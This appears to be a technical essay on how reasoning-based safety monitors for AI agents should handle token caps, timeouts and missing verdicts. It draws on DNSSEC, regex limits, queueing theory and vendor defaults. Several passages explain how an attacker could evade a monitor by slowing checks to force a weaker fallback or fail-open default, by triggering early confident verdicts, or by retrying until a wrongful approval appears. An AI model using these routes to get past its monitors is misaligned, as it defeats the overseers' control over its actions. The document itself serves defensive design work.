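| A command changes only project files | A list of the files | Run the command in a sandbox that blocks all other changes | Whether the changes are harmful |
| The user approved a deletion | The position of the user's message | Look up the message and confirm who sent it | Whether the message covers this deletion |
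| A script deletes only a temporary copy | The location of every file after each step | Check each step against the one before | Whether anyone still needs the copy |
| An answer gives no dangerous help with chemistry | No agreed form of proof | None | The whole question |

The first three claims concern facts that software can record. The last depends on what counts as dangerous help, and nobody has a formal definition that a simple checker could apply. An agent could argue that its answer is harmless, but the argument could be persuasive without proving this, so the monitor would still have to reason about it. The argument would also give the agent more control over the monitor's input.

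### What a cap did to DNS security checks

KeyTrap, a security flaw disclosed in February 2024, came from a check with no cap on how much work it could do. The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Its security extension, DNSSEC, lets domain owners sign their records so that resolvers, the servers that look up names, can detect forgeries.

Each DNSSEC signature carries a tag that identifies the key needed to check it. There are only 65,536 possible tags, so two keys sometimes share one. The standard required resolvers to try every key with a matching tag, and later guidance recommended trying every signature too. This kept a domain reachable even if some of its keys or signatures were faulty. But with k matching keys and s signatures, a resolver might need k × s checks before rejecting a response.

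*The Harder You Try, The Harder You Fail* (Heftrig, Schulmann and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of a single malicious response. One resolver normally used about 811,500 processor instructions to look up a signed domain. Under attack it used about 1.7 trillion, roughly two million times as many. Other resolvers stalled for between about a minute and 16 hours. The least affected one happened to store at most 126 keys. All the resolvers tested had implemented a requirement from 1999 to try every key.

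The developers' first patches limited the number of failed signature checks per lookup to 32, 16 or zero, depending on the resolver. Heftrig and colleagues could still overload patched resolvers by spreading the work over several lookups or by triggering work that the limit did not count. The first patch that withstood all their attacks combined three limits: four keys with the same tag, 16 failed checks, and eight checks in total for a type of request that returns many records. Unbound, another patched resolver, still needed as much processing for an attack request as for eight ordinary ones.

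These limits can reject unusual but valid data. Heftrig and colleagues examined the top million domains and found only two with keys that shared a tag, and neither had more than two such keys. In a message to DNS engineers, Weber (2024) warned that domains with more than two to four keys sharing a tag might stop working, depending on the resolver. Weber considered this the right behaviour and wanted the standard to reflect it.

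A text-sharing site became unreachable within two days of the patch for BIND 9, a widely used resolver, as Nordhoff (2024) reported in *KeyTrap fix breaks resolving semi-bogus paste.debian.net/snow-crash.org*. The site's address depended on a domain that had valid signatures as well as some that had expired a year earlier. Earlier versions of BIND had ignored the expired signatures, but Nordhoff suspected that they now counted towards the new limit on failures. Nordhoff also pointed out that a resolver can discard an expired signature without running any slow cryptographic checks. A limit that counted only those checks would have been less likely to block the site.

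The Internet Systems Consortium maintains BIND, and its *BIND 9 Security Release and Multi-Vendor Vulnerability Handling* explains why the designers of DNS left most limits out of the standard. A limit of two keys per domain, for example, would have ruled out later arrangements in which several companies sign the same domain. The original 1987 specification told programmers to limit the work done for each request, but let them choose the numbers. Developers can change a limit in their own software much more easily than one in a worldwide standard.

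Another proposal would make the domain's owner responsible for avoiding the extra work, much as proof-carrying code does with a program's author. The draft *Collision Free Keytags for DNSSEC* (Andrews, 2025) would require domains that use new signature algorithms to choose keys with different tags, so that resolvers could find the right key immediately. The draft expired in September 2025 and left open how to treat existing algorithms.

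A capped DNSSEC check fails more safely than a capped reasoning monitor. When the resolver reaches its limit, it reports an error instead of accepting an unverified signature. A language model that has to answer early may approve a dangerous action, and its verdict looks the same as one based on complete reasoning.

### How reasoning length affects accuracy

The effect of a cap depends on how early the model settles on its answer. He et al. cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning at different points on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and made it answer immediately. It got 13% right with the first quarter of its reasoning, 33% with half, and 60% with three quarters. These figures closely followed the share of problems for which the answer had already appeared in the part they kept.

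Verdicts about harmful text seem to form much earlier. In Na's tests, a monitor was about as confident near the start of its reasoning as just before its verdict. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found something similar when models decided whether to refuse a request. The model's internal state at the first reasoning token strongly predicted the decision, and later passages that looked like careful deliberation had little influence. These models were judging requests made to them, so the result is only indirect evidence about separate monitors.

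In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), researchers trained versions of a guardrail on explanations of different lengths, some only one sentence long. Longer explanations brought no significant benefit, and the researchers concluded that concise reasoning is enough for safety classification. But a very low cap may not be safe for every existing monitor, because it may stop a more verbose model partway through its argument, even if a model trained on one-sentence explanations learns to reach its verdict within that length.

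More reasoning can also make some results worse. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that reasoning improved overall accuracy in detecting unsafe text but could reduce the share of harmful cases caught at critical thresholds. In some examples, the model grew more confident in a wrong classification as it kept reasoning. This is consistent with Na's finding that a classifier caught over four times as many harmful cases as a reasoning monitor when false alarms were limited to 1%.

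The argument against a cap is that monitors need to deliberate to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones about sensitive subjects. *ThinkGuard* (2025) argues that guardrails trained only to predict labels often fail to make this distinction and are more vulnerable to deceptive prompts. Its own guardrail learns from written explanations but gives its verdict before explaining it. Any benefit from the explanations must therefore come mainly from training, and a cap that cut off the explanation would not change the verdict.

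On tasks with many dependent steps, the benefit of a larger reasoning budget depends on the model. *BeyondBench* (2025) varied the budget on simple algorithmic problems. GPT-5-nano's accuracy rose from 52% with minimal reasoning to 96% with a high budget. GPT-5 and o3 scored about 97% at every setting, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell slightly, from 90% to 88%. The small model's large gain matters because operators often choose small models as monitors to save time and money.

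Accuracy can also stay the same across budgets because the test did not vary the length of the reasoning much. Verma found that accuracy on school mathematics did not change when the requested budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. But the model, Qwen3-8B, often did not match the requested budgets, so its reasoning length varied much less than the requests did. The problems may also have been easy enough to solve with short reasoning.

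Zhang and colleagues object in *When Reasoning Goes Astray* that a cap stops useful reasoning as well as endless repetition. They built a classifier that reads a model's attention patterns and sorts its reasoning into four states: direct answering, useful reflection, excessive reflection and looping. It scored 89.8 out of 100 on average across five models. When it detected trouble, the system adjusted the model's attention instead of stopping the model, which reduced the share of looping responses by 9.8 percentage points. An operator would still need a cap for the remaining loops, but could set it higher if fewer responses ran that far.

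An operator can measure the loss for a particular monitor by repeating He and colleagues' experiment on recorded checks, cutting the reasoning at several lengths, forcing a verdict each time and finding the length after which verdicts stop changing. The test should include difficult cases, because an average over ordinary traffic could hide the few that need long reasoning.

### Stopping early with a statistical guarantee

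The stopping rule in *Conformal Thinking*, by Wang and colleagues, ends reasoning when the model's confidence rises above an upper threshold or falls below a lower one. The lower threshold rises as the model uses more tokens, so the model has to keep gaining confidence to continue. Without the lower threshold, difficult problems often ran to the full budget because the model never became confident enough to stop.

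Besides the acceptable error rate ε, the developer chooses a small probability δ that thresholds set on problems with known answers will fail to achieve it. If R is the true error rate caused by early stopping on new problems, the guarantee is

P(R ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

With ε = 5% and δ = 10%, for example, at least 90% of possible sets of test problems would produce thresholds with a true error rate of 5% or less. To achieve this, the method adds a safety margin that is larger when there are fewer test problems. In an experiment with 50 test problems, thresholds chosen without the margin often exceeded the target error rate, while those chosen with it generally stayed below the target.

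The guarantee assumes that new problems resemble the test problems, that the error rate only rises or only falls as a threshold is raised, and that adding the lower threshold does not interfere with the upper one. Wang and colleagues set thresholds on one kind of problem and tested them on another. Thresholds set on mathematics problems still met their targets on science questions, but a lower threshold set on problems with short reasoning was less reliable on those with long reasoning. They tested only mathematics and science, partly because existing confidence measures do not work well for less structured tasks.

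An attacker can raise the error rate much more by finding inputs on which the monitor becomes confident too early and sending them repeatedly. Suppose early stopping causes errors on 2% of ordinary inputs, and an attacker who sends 5% of all traffic makes the monitor fail every time. The overall error rate rises to 0.95 × 2% + 5% = 6.9%, and the rate on the attacker's inputs is 100%. The guarantee for early stopping is an average over inputs, which the attacker can choose. Keyed hashing avoids this problem because its guarantee averages over a random key that the server keeps secret.

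Even without an attacker, an overall error rate can be misleading. On a harder set of mathematics problems, Chen and Li's method reduced wrong answers from 30.3% of all problems to 5.8%, below its target of 6.5%. But the model answered only about 22% of the problems, so roughly a quarter of its answers were wrong. Safety checks have a similar problem when dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a monitor that approves everything is wrong only 0.1% of the time and meets a 1% target.

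An operator can instead set a target for the share of dangerous actions that the monitor approves and choose the threshold using only dangerous examples. With n examples and a target of α, Chen and Li's rule approves nothing unless (n + 1)α is at least 1, so a target of 0.1% requires at least 999 dangerous examples. Those examples must also resemble the dangerous actions the monitor will face, and an attacker has a strong incentive to try something different.

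## What should happen when the monitor reaches its time limit?

When a check runs out of time, the system has no verdict on the waiting action and can allow it, block it, ask a person or run a quicker check. Blocking is the better default for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending private data to a stranger, but allowing can be reasonable when an action is easy to reverse. A timeout also shortens the wait for everyone else who uses the monitor, but only if the server stops the slow check and the software doesn't keep restarting it.

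### How an unfinished match becomes "no match"

Regular-expression software has long had limits of this kind. PCRE, the matching library in PHP and many other programs, counts calls to its internal matching function. According to PCRE's changelog, the default limit is 10 million, and the library returns a dedicated error code when a match exceeds it. .NET uses a timer instead. According to Microsoft's *Best practices for regular expressions in .NET*, the timer is off unless the developer sets it, and the matcher raises an exception (an error that interrupts the program) when time runs out.

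A limit adds a third outcome to "match" and "no match", and many programs have code for only two. In PHP, for example, the function `preg_match` returns 1 for a match, 0 for no match and `false` for an error, such as reaching the limit. A program that tests only whether the result counts as true treats an error the same as no match.

Whether this mistake is dangerous depends on what a match means. Microsoft's *RegexMatchTimeoutException Class* includes a sample function that checks whether a text is valid and returns false if the matcher keeps timing out. A match there means the text is acceptable, so the function fails closed. In a firewall, the patterns usually describe attacks, so returning false treats the request as harmless and the firewall silently fails open. Microsoft's advice on handling timeouts includes the option of assuming there is no match, which would be a bad choice for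 a firewall.

ModSecurity, an open-source web application firewall, handles the third outcome explicitly. Its recommended configuration file sets PCRE's limit to 1,000. If a match exceeds that limit, the firewall sets a flag, and a separate rule denies the flagged request. Without that rule, the firewall would treat an interrupted attack pattern as not matching and pass the request to the next check. The recommended file also starts the firewall in detection-only mode to avoid disruption after installation, so the rule blocks nothing until the operator turns blocking on.

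Failing closed can also block legitimate requests. Liferay, which makes software for company websites, documents a case in which an ordinary request for a page's scripts exceeded the limit, so ModSecurity blocked it and users could not log in. Liferay solved this by raising the limit. Debian (2016) had already raised it from 1,000 to 100,000 in its own version of the configuration. The higher limit interrupts fewer legitimate requests, but it also allows an attacker's request a hundred times as many steps.

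ModSecurity rejects request bodies larger than about 13 MB, but if a website's response is larger than 512 KB, it inspects the first part and lets the rest through. A comment in the configuration file describes this as "somewhat less secure" but adds that it does not break legitimate pages.

Software that reads a reasoning monitor's output can also make the two-outcome mistake. Suppose it allows an action unless the output contains the word "unsafe". If the monitor runs out of time before writing its verdict, the word is missing and the action goes ahead. Software that requires an explicit approval avoids this.

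### Elapsed time and counted steps

A timer limits the delay, which is what matters to a waiting agent, but it makes the outcome depend on how busy the machine is. Microsoft warns that a timeout may only mean the limit was too low for a heavily loaded machine. The same action could get a verdict when the machine is idle but none when it is busy. The timer is also approximate because, according to Microsoft's *Regex.MatchTimeout Property*, the matcher stops at its next timing check after the interval has passed.

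A count of steps does not depend on how busy the machine is. If a text exceeds PCRE's limit on one machine, it will exceed it on any other with the same pattern, settings and version. Developers can therefore reproduce the failure in a test, and so can an attacker with a copy of the software.

The developer also has to know what the counter covers. PCRE restarts its count at each position in the text where a match could begin, so with a limit of 1,000, a single search of a 20,000-character text could take up to 20 million counted steps. The count also does not directly limit memory use, so PCRE2, the library's successor, restricts it with a separate limit on search depth.

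A reasoning monitor's token cap serves as its step limit, but the operator still needs a timeout in case the server is slow. Unlike PCRE, a model that samples its tokens may reach the cap on one attempt and finish early on the next, even on the same input.

If the timer starts when a request joins the queue, it also counts the time spent waiting for checks on other people's requests. A harmless action that needs a one-second check can then time out before the monitor starts reading it.

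### Why a limit helps everyone in the queue

Queueing theory has a standard formula for the mean wait when one server handles requests in order of arrival and the requests arrive at random:

W = λE[S²]/(2(1 − ρ)).

Here λ is the number of requests per second, S is the time one request takes, and E[S²] is the mean of S². The load ρ, the fraction of time the server is busy, is λ times the mean of S.

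Rare slow requests have a large effect because the formula squares each check's duration. A 60-second check occupies the server for 60 times as long as a one-second check, so a new request is 60 times as likely to arrive while it is running. That request then waits, on average, 60 times as long for the check to finish. The 60-second check therefore adds 3,600 times as much to the numerator as a one-second check.

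The table shows the effect for a monitor that receives one request every two seconds.

| Duration of checks | Mean duration | Load | Mean wait before a check starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All take 1 s | 1.00 s | 50% | 0.5 s |
| 1% take 60 s, the rest 1 s | 1.59 s | 80% | 45 s |
| The same, but the server stops any check at 10 s | 1.09 s | 55% | 1.1 s |

When one check in a hundred is slow, everyone waits about 90 times as long. A ten-second limit removes nearly all of that delay, but 1% of checks then end without a verdict. At 43,200 requests a day, the system has to handle 432 requests daily without a verdict from the monitor.

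The limit also raises the amount of slow traffic the server can handle. Once the load reaches 100%, the backlog grows for as long as the traffic continues. Without a limit, this happens when 1.7% of checks take 60 seconds, but with the ten-second limit, about 11% of checks have to be slow. An attacker who can send enough slow requests will still overload the monitor, just as attackers could overload PHP servers with colliding keys despite timeouts.

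Real servers generate text for many requests at once, so their waits will differ from these, but a few long checks can still delay the rest.

### Cancelling the work and limiting retries

A timeout shortens the queue only if the server cancels the work when the calling program abandons the request. If the callers in the example give up after ten seconds but the server keeps working for the full 60, the slow request gets no verdict and the mean wait for the other requests is still 45 seconds.

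Retries can undo the benefit even if cancellation works. The table extends the example. It assumes that each slow check would need 60 seconds on every attempt and that the server runs the attempts one after another.

| Treatment of the slow 1% | Server time for each | Load | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at 10 s, no retry | 10 s | 55% | 1.1 s |
| Stop at 10 s, retry twice with the same limit | 30 s | 65% | 7.0 s |
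| Stop at 10 s, retry with limits of 20 s and 40 s | 70 s | 85% | 81 s |
| Abandon at 10 s without cancelling, retry once | 120 s | 110% | Grows without limit |

With increasing limits, the mean wait is longer than with no timeout, because the server spends 70 seconds on a 60-second check and still produces no verdict. Without cancellation, one retry is enough to overload the server.

Microsoft's sample function increases its limit in this way. It tries for one second, pauses for a quarter of a second and tries again for two. A text that always times out takes about 3.25 seconds in total, although the code sets a maximum of two seconds. Microsoft recommends few retries because timeouts caused by excessive backtracking are "always reproducible". A retry helps only when the cause was temporary, such as a busy machine.

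A retry is more likely to succeed with a language model because the length of its reasoning varies between attempts, but its verdict can vary too. Suppose a monitor wrongly approves a dangerous action on 5% of attempts and runs out of time on the rest. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An operator should therefore limit the total number of times the monitor reviews an action, including reviews that start when the agent asks again.

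According to OpenAI, Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. Anything other than a denial resets the consecutive count. It is unclear from the documentation whether a timeout also resets it. If it does, occasional timeouts could postpone the interruption for three consecutive denials, but not the one for ten denials in 50 reviews.

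### Four responses to a missing verdict

| Response | Main advantage | Main risk | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the action | Work continues | A dangerous action runs unexamined | Actions that are easy to undo |
| Block the action | Nothing runs unexamined | Legitimate work stops | Actions that could do lasting harm |
| Ask a person | A person may know what the user wanted | People are slow and miss things | Rare, important decisions with someone available |
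| Run a cheaper check | The system still gets a verdict | The verdict is less reliable | Actions of moderate risk |

A simple calculation helps with the choice between allowing and blocking. Let p be the chance that an unchecked action is dangerous, H the harm it does if it is, and B the cost of blocking a harmless action. Blocking has the lower expected cost when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, that is, when

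p > B/(B + H).

If the harm is permanent and 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary block, the system should block whenever p is above about 0.1%. If someone can undo the action, so that the harm is only twice as bad as an unnecessary block, the system should block only when p is above a third. In the snapshot of Codex's traffic, the reviewer denied 7 of 720 actions, or about 1%. If p equals that rate, the system should block in the first case and allow in the second.

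That rate is a rough guide, because the checks that time out are not a random sample. Difficult cases may take longer to judge, and an attacker may have slowed the check on purpose. An operator should estimate p by having someone review a sample of timed-out actions, and should expect p to change if an attacker targets the system.

The best argument for allowing the action is that people get round checks that interrupt them too often. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated Codex users switch to a mode in which the environment enforces no rules, or write very broad exceptions. A sizable minority of internal users had allowed every command beginning with `python`. A monitor that blocks work whenever it is slow could push more users to do this, leaving them with less protection than if it had let a few harmless actions through. The system can record the actions it allows and check them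 later, which is useful as long as someone can still reverse them.

Blocking is less disruptive if the agent can find another way to do the job. Of the seven denials in the snapshot, four led to a safer alternative and three led the agent to stop and ask the user. But a denial normally comes with an explanation, which helps the agent choose its next step. After a timeout, the agent gets no explanation except that the check did not finish, so it may have more trouble finding an action that will pass.

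A person may know whether the files matter or whether a colleague has already made a backup. But reviewers have limited time. In the queueing example, sending 1% of checks to a person means 18 reviews an hour, which take 36 minutes at two minutes each. If slow inputs raise the share to 5%, there are 90 reviews an hour, or three hours of work every hour. Tired reviewers are also likely to start approving things without reading them. Even without such pressure, people missed most of the dangerous commands in the study that Anthropic commissioned. During a long overnight task, there may also be nobody to ask.

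A check that uses less compute, such as a classifier that outputs one token, has a worst-case bound on its work, so it should still finish when the reasoning monitor does not. The operator can run it first and save its answer as a fallback. In a cascade, the reasoning stage usually runs because an earlier check found the action suspicious, so falling back to that check's answer means blocking the action. If the fallback is a different, weaker check that can approve the action, an attacker who can delay the reasoning monitor can choose to face the weaker check.

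An operator can't always tell from a command's name whether its effects are reversible. `git reset --hard` discards changes that a programmer has not yet saved to the project's history, but does little harm if there are none. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that before such an action, Claude Code runs a separate command to check for unsaved work and tells the monitor the result. A small program can do this check without any reasoning. Operators can also make some actions reversible, for example by copying files before the agent deletes them, but they can't undo the leak of a secret outside the company.

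A few kinds of action are better controlled without depending on the monitor. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes rules that always prompt a person about a chosen command, such as sending code to a shared repository, and rules that always block one. Claude Code applies both before it runs the monitor, so a slow monitor doesn't affect them. A user can also state a restriction in conversation, but it may be lost when the software shortens the transcript, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for a lasting guarantee.

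A sender who can cause delays gains some influence over the outcome whichever automatic default the operator chooses, as the attack on Bro showed. If everyone shares one queue, the sender can also influence what happens to other people's actions. The operator can reduce this influence by using the limits on length, compute and escalation described earlier to make delays harder to cause, and by choosing the default separately for each kind of action. The sender then cannot use delays to get a permanently harmful action approved, but can still obstruct useful ones.

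### What current products do

Microsoft's filter for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud service fails open. *Content filtering*, a 2024 Microsoft page, explained that if the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request completes without filtering, and the statement was still there in November 2025. The response carries the usual success code, and the only sign of the problem is an error message in the filter results. A developer who wants to fail closed has to check for that message and withhold the text. The filter consists of classifiers, which should time out less often than a reasoning monitor, and it mostly screens text that an application can still hold back. The same default would be harder to defend for an agent that deletes files.

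Google lets customers choose what happens when Model Armor, its screening service, fails to process a request to a Discovery Engine assistant. According to Google Cloud's *Discovery Engine V1BETA API*, the default is to reject the request, and the alternative is to let it proceed unchanged. Model Armor also screens requests to Gemini models through a separate connection, described in Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, and the default there may be different.

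Claude Code denies an action if Anthropic's server returns no verdict on it. This can happen when the check times out, the response ends too early, or another program between the user and the server has altered the results. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, Claude Code can end the agent's turn. If the server does not review the session at all, Claude Code falls back to sending its own requests to a monitoring model rather than proceeding without a check.

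If the monitor blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user about each action. If no user is present, the action does not run and the agent continues with other work. When Claude Code has no verdict because it can't interpret the monitor's response, it blocks the action without the usual notification. This is safe, but a user may take a while to realise why the agent is making no progress.

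Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial. After a denial, it tells the agent not to pursue the same result by a workaround, and to find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. OpenAI's documentation describes execution continuing once the reviewer approves, which implies that a timed-out action does not run, but it doesn't state this explicitly. Users can override a recent denial for one retry of that exact action. The retry still goes through the reviewer, so even an action the user has approved depends on the automated check.

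Vaughan (2026) notes in *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* that OpenAI first published a dedicated page on this behaviour on May 11, 2026. Before then, the details were scattered across release notes and source code comments. Companies that deploy such a tool need to know what it does after a timeout, and the surest way to find out is to cause one in a test.

### The limit that crashed Cloudflare's software

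Code that handles an exceeded limit rarely runs in ordinary use, so a mistake in it can stay hidden for a long time. On November 18, 2025, such a mistake took down much of Cloudflare's network. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, published an account of the outage the same day.

Cloudflare scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. The scoring model relies on a file that lists its features, the request traits used to compute the score. To save time, the software reserved memory for at most 200 features, far more than the 60 or so in use. Then a change to database permissions caused the query that builds the file to return duplicate rows, and the list grew beyond 200. The file failed to load, and because the code did not handle that error, the whole program crashed and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

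The limit was sensible because it kept memory use within a known bound. But the software had no safe response to exceeding it, such as continuing with the last file that had worked. The crash made the system fail closed, although nobody had decided that websites should become unreachable whenever bot scoring was unavailable. An older version of Cloudflare's software did not crash but gave every request a score of zero, so customers whose rules blocked likely bots turned away real visitors.

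The cause was hard to recognise because Cloudflare rebuilt the file every five minutes, and at first only some of the database servers had the new permissions. Good and bad files alternated, so the network kept recovering and failing. Engineers initially suspected an attack. The trouble began at about 11:20 UTC, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were back to normal at 17:06. As in the 2019 outage, ordinary tests had not covered the case that failed.

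Prince wrote that the company would check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users, add more switches that turn features off worldwide, and review how each part of the software behaves after an error. An operator can apply the same approach to a monitor by deliberately exceeding each of its limits. The tests would include a prompt one token too long, a token cap reached in the middle of the reasoning, a timeout, a garbled verdict and a server that doesn't respond. For each, the operator would check whether the action ran, whether the model stopped working, how many retries followed and whether anyone received a warning. The operator would also cause many timeouts at once, because a fallback that works for a single check may fail when hundreds of checks use it together.
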